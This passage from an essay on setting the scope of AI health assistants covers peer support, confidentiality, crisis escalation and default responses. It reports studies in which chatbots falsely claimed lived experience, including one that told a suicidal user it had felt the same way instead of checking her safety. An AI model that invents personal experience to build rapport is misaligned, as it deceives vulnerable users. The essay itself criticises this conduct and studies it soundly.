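This doesn't work when nobody knows which conditions the person has. The FDA also asked its advisers about a version of the depression software that people could buy without a prescription. It would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness in people who had not seen a clinician. Someone who feels low may be grieving, depressed or in the low phase of bipolar disorder, and these need different care. If the software picks the wrong one, it may then correctly apply the rules for a condition the person doesn't have.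 The FDA asked what evidence such a product would need but did not propose an answer.

### Peer support without lived experience

A daughter caring for a mother with dementia writes that she feels guilty about wanting a break. On a caregivers' forum, someone would reply that they had felt guilty too. The same reply from an AI health assistant would be false.

Human peer specialists must have lived experience to do the job. Awadalla and colleagues recommend that applicants for certification attest to their own experience and describe how they dealt with its challenges. An AI has no such history, so it would have no personal stories to tell even if it were given the peer specialist's permission to tell them.

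Some models claim experiences they haven't had. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared replies on forums for dementia caregivers with those of three models told to answer as peers. Llama-3.1 sometimes claimed to have been through something similar. GPT-4o-mini usually avoided this with phrases such as "many caregivers share these feelings", which is true whoever writes it. Some replies took a middle course by saying "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests that the model has experience of listening to caregivers. The models were small or older, and the researchers didn't ask caregivers what they thought of the replies.

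People can feel closer to a chatbot that pretends to have recovered from an eating disorder. In *Collective Voice* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), 26 people with eating disorders used two chatbots for ten days each and compared them. One presented itself as a mentor who had recovered from an eating disorder, and the other as a lay mentor with no such history.

| | "Recovered" mentor | Lay mentor | No difference |
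|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| More emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| More useful information | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| More trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Preferred overall | 9 | 13 | 4 |

The developers had instructed the model to speak as someone who had recovered, though no such person existed. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but many assumed that its stories drew on real people's recoveries. The stories gave several participants hope, but one felt further from recovery after hearing from someone who had already recovered.

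Choi and colleagues see such a chatbot as a way to extend support that is scarce and risky for human mentors, some of whom find that their own symptoms return. Peggy Swarbrick, who studies peer support at Rutgers University, is much more doubtful. In Rutgers' *Keeping the “Human” in Human Services*, she accepts AI that helps a human peer supporter find a food pantry or plan a group meeting, but distinguishes this from AI that acts as a peer by itself.

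Her case doesn't depend on human peers always giving better answers. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), six mental health professionals assessed 12 peer supporters practising on a simulated client and found that the supporters missed signs of distress and gave advice too early. An AI might do better at both, but it can't truthfully tell a client that it has been through something similar.

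The scope should therefore bar any claim to personal experience but permit plain sympathy, such as "that sounds exhausting". Goel and colleagues also suggest that an assistant help people find real caregivers' stories, shared with consent and clearly sourced, and direct them to a human peer when they need shared experience. Under this rule, some users would lose the bond that most of Choi's participants felt with the chatbot that claimed personal experience. The loss of trust would be smaller, because most participants saw no difference in trust between the two chatbots. More of them also preferred the chatbot that made no such claim.

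### Confidences

Oregon's rules require traditional health workers to keep what people tell them confidential. Workers must also obey the laws on reporting harm, abuse or neglect, while making every effort to involve the person in planning what happens next. Awadalla and colleagues want every peer specialist's code of ethics to cover both duties. A worker can handle the conflict between them by explaining early on what she can't keep confidential.

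It is less clear who has these duties when a user tells an AI about abuse. Reporting laws generally place them on people in particular jobs. If no employee reads the conversation, perhaps nobody has to report it. If a nurse at the clinic reads it, she may have to. A company could then limit its obligations by not having employees read conversations, even though a user in danger needs someone to notice and help.

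The assistant can keep what the user said private and give them a number to call, ask permission to involve someone else, or alert a person without permission. The first option respects privacy but may feel dismissive. In *Adolescent and Young Adult Preferences for the Delivery of Caring Contacts*, a young person said that the automatic "call this number" reply to a survey answer about suicidal thoughts "doesn't really seem helpful to me".

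Alerting someone without permission can also discourage people from asking for help, since they often confide in an AI precisely because nobody else will find out. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave community health workers in Rajasthan, India, a WhatsApp chatbot and did not share the workers' conversations with their supervisors. One worker told it that she had mixed up the vaccines for two babies in a crowded session. She was relieved to read in its reply that she could give the missed vaccines the following month. She said she didn't take some questions to nurses or doctors. A supervisor would have wanted to know about the mistake, but if the chatbot had reported it, the worker would probably have stopped asking it questions.

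That case could wait, but suicidal thoughts may need an immediate response. One of Choi's participants told the "recovered" chatbot that she often felt she wanted to die, and that the feeling was stronger at dawn, "like right now". She asked whether it had ever felt that way. It replied that it had gone through these feelings a lot, and that music and writing had helped. A human peer might truthfully say the same, but should also find out whether she is safe, because claiming to have had the same feelings is a poor substitute for asking, especially when the claim is invented.

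When there is immediate danger to life, the assistant should ask directly about safety and connect the user to a crisis worker, with permission if possible. Sending the police automatically would be a mistake because most alarms would probably be false, and an unexpected visit can frighten someone out of ever asking for help again. A trained person should review the conversation within minutes and decide whether to send them. Swarbrick and Nev Jones likewise want organisations that use AI in peer support to write down what happens when a crisis escalates.

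Abuse also requires a trained person, though not always within minutes. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that her stepfather hits her. If the assistant alerts the adult who pays for the account, that adult may be the stepfather. The scope should never treat the account holder as the safe contact, and the reviewer should involve the girl in the next step wherever that is safe. The FDA asked its advisers whether their answers about the depression software would change for users aged 21 or younger. Their answers should change on this point, because a child usually can't choose where she lives or who sees her phone.

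Whatever the company decides, users need to know before they start typing. A notice that "a nurse may read this if you seem to be in danger" will stop some people from confiding. Hiding the practice would get more disclosures only until users learned of it.

### When the user goes elsewhere

An assistant that keeps to its scope may lose the user to one that doesn't. Community health workers in Nyalenda, Kenya, faced similar pressure from neighbours who wanted injections.

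Delegates at the MHRA's workshop foresaw the same conflict. They wanted strong technical limits on regulated products, but recognised that these could put people off and that general-purpose chatbots may not have them. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources. The workshop report gives no figures on how many people switch to unregulated chatbots.

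The recommendation's weakness is that most people who ask general chatbots about health have no regulated assistant to use instead. If those chatbots stopped answering, the man with the blood pressure pill would have to search the internet or guess. But the delegates are right that limiting one product achieves little if the user can get the forbidden answer from another in seconds.

The better course for a developer is to keep the limits and make the assistant useful enough that people stay. Loosening the limits would keep users but defeat the purpose, and accepting the loss would leave those users to rely on whatever advice they find elsewhere. The man has good reason to leave if the assistant only says "I can't answer that." Telling him "the pharmacist will answer before your eight o'clock dose" offers something a general chatbot can't. The assistant can also tell him that if he gets advice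 elsewhere to change the dose, he should show it to the pharmacist before acting on it. Some people will still leave, particularly those whose clinic doesn't reply on time.

### Choosing a default

No list of doubtful cases will be complete, so an assistant also needs a default for requests the list doesn't cover. Most defaults are versions of these four.

| Default | What the user gets | When it works | When it fails |
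|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No help with the request | The act would be barred anyway | The user has a real need and nowhere else to take it |
| Refer | A person or place to go to | Someone can see the user in time | The user can't go, or has heard it too often |
| Give general information and refer | Facts that hold for most people, and somewhere to go | The facts are safe for nearly everyone | This user is an exception |
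| Ask a supervisor | A person's answer about their own case | The supervisor replies before the decision is due | Nobody replies |

Asking a supervisor will often be the best of these options in a well-staffed clinic, but it can go badly, as Ramjee and colleagues found. Their chatbot answered from a collection of documents that doctors had checked. When it had no answer, it sent the question to the nurse-midwives who supervise the community health workers, and passed on a reply once at least three nurse-midwives agreed.

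Over 107 days, it sent on 264 questions in this way. The 15 nurse-midwives received 6,915 requests and accepted 1,491. They agreed on answers to 19 questions, taking 59 hours on average, and by then the workers had usually found an answer elsewhere. The nurse-midwives already had full-time jobs, and some worried about the extra work and about being held responsible for their replies. A single supervisor on duty, with paid time to answer, would probably have done better.

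The right default depends heavily on the harm of delay and on who is available, as two cases show. In the first, a woman who has felt tired for months asks whether the low iron in her blood test explains it. The second is the woman with heart failure and diarrhoea.

| | A supervisor can reply in time | No supervisor can |
|---|---|---|
| Low iron, tired for months | Ask the supervisor | Give general information and suggest a routine appointment |
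| Heart failure, diarrhoea since morning | Ask the supervisor for a reply within the hour, and list the danger signs now | Refer her to urgent care now |

The tired woman could wait 59 hours without much harm. If nobody is available, it is safe to tell her that low iron is one of many causes of tiredness and that a clinician should find out why hers is low. A plain refusal would be unhelpful, but it would probably delay her by only a few days.

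For the woman with heart failure, an answer after 59 hours would be useless. General information is also the wrong default, because "drink plenty" is good advice for most people with diarrhoea but could harm her. If it is Saturday night and the clinic is closed, she needs an out-of-hours doctor. If she can't reach one, she needs instructions that her own clinicians wrote for this situation when she was well. If they wrote none, the assistant has no answer that is both safe and within scope. It should tell her so plainly and keep trying to find a person who can help her.

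So the default has to vary with the situation rather than be a single setting for the whole product. The assistant should first check for danger signs, then ask how soon the user has to decide, and then choose what to do based on who is on duty.

### Who should settle recurring doubts?

When the same doubt about scope keeps coming up, someone should settle it and write the answer down, and who that is depends on the question. Only a regulator can say whether interpreting blood tests makes a product a medical device. Clinicians should decide how to combine rules for heart failure and diarrhoea. Questions about peer support should go to peers. Awadalla and colleagues recommend that an impartial board of certified peer workers review alleged breaches of their ethics code, and a similar board could rule on what an AI may say about other people's recoveries.

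The developer should supply the conversations and explain what the system can do, but not have the deciding vote, because it may earn more from a wider scope. The clinic also has a reason to let the assistant answer more by itself if its pharmacist is overworked. A small panel could include a clinician from outside the clinic, a lay health worker and a patient.

Such a panel also has to hear about unclear cases that the assistant didn't detect. The MHRA's delegates pointed out that users may not know when a product has gone beyond its purpose, and suggested that outside clinicians and the health system act as "smoke detectors". They also wanted a way to report such cases, perhaps like the systems for reporting software security flaws.

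Ramjee and colleagues' chatbot is an example of how a ruling can become part of a scope. The nurse-midwives' answers entered its document collection only after doctors had approved them, which matters because three people can agree and still be wrong. Sometimes the official documents cause the doubt. Test users asked the chatbot 374 questions, and three of its nine inaccurate answers came from discrepancies in government-approved material, such as inconsistent doses. The team added doctor-verified answers and instructed the chatbot to prioritize recent updates. A panel that finds such a conflict should also tell whoever wrote the document, since human health workers read it too.

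If an assistant has a written scope, the panel's ruling should become a new entry in it, in the same template as the others, with the reason and a review date. In the heart failure case, the entry might bar the assistant from giving general advice about fluids to anyone with a fluid limit, list the danger signs, and require it to send the question to the heart failure nurse for an answer within the hour. The developer would then turn the original conversation and several variations into tests. It would also rerun the old tests, because an instruction to be careful about fluids could make the assistant refuse to tell a healthy traveller with diarrhoea to drink.

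If the nurse gives nearly the same answer the next hundred times, the clinicians can consider making it a standing order, but if her answers vary by patient, she should keep answering the question herself.
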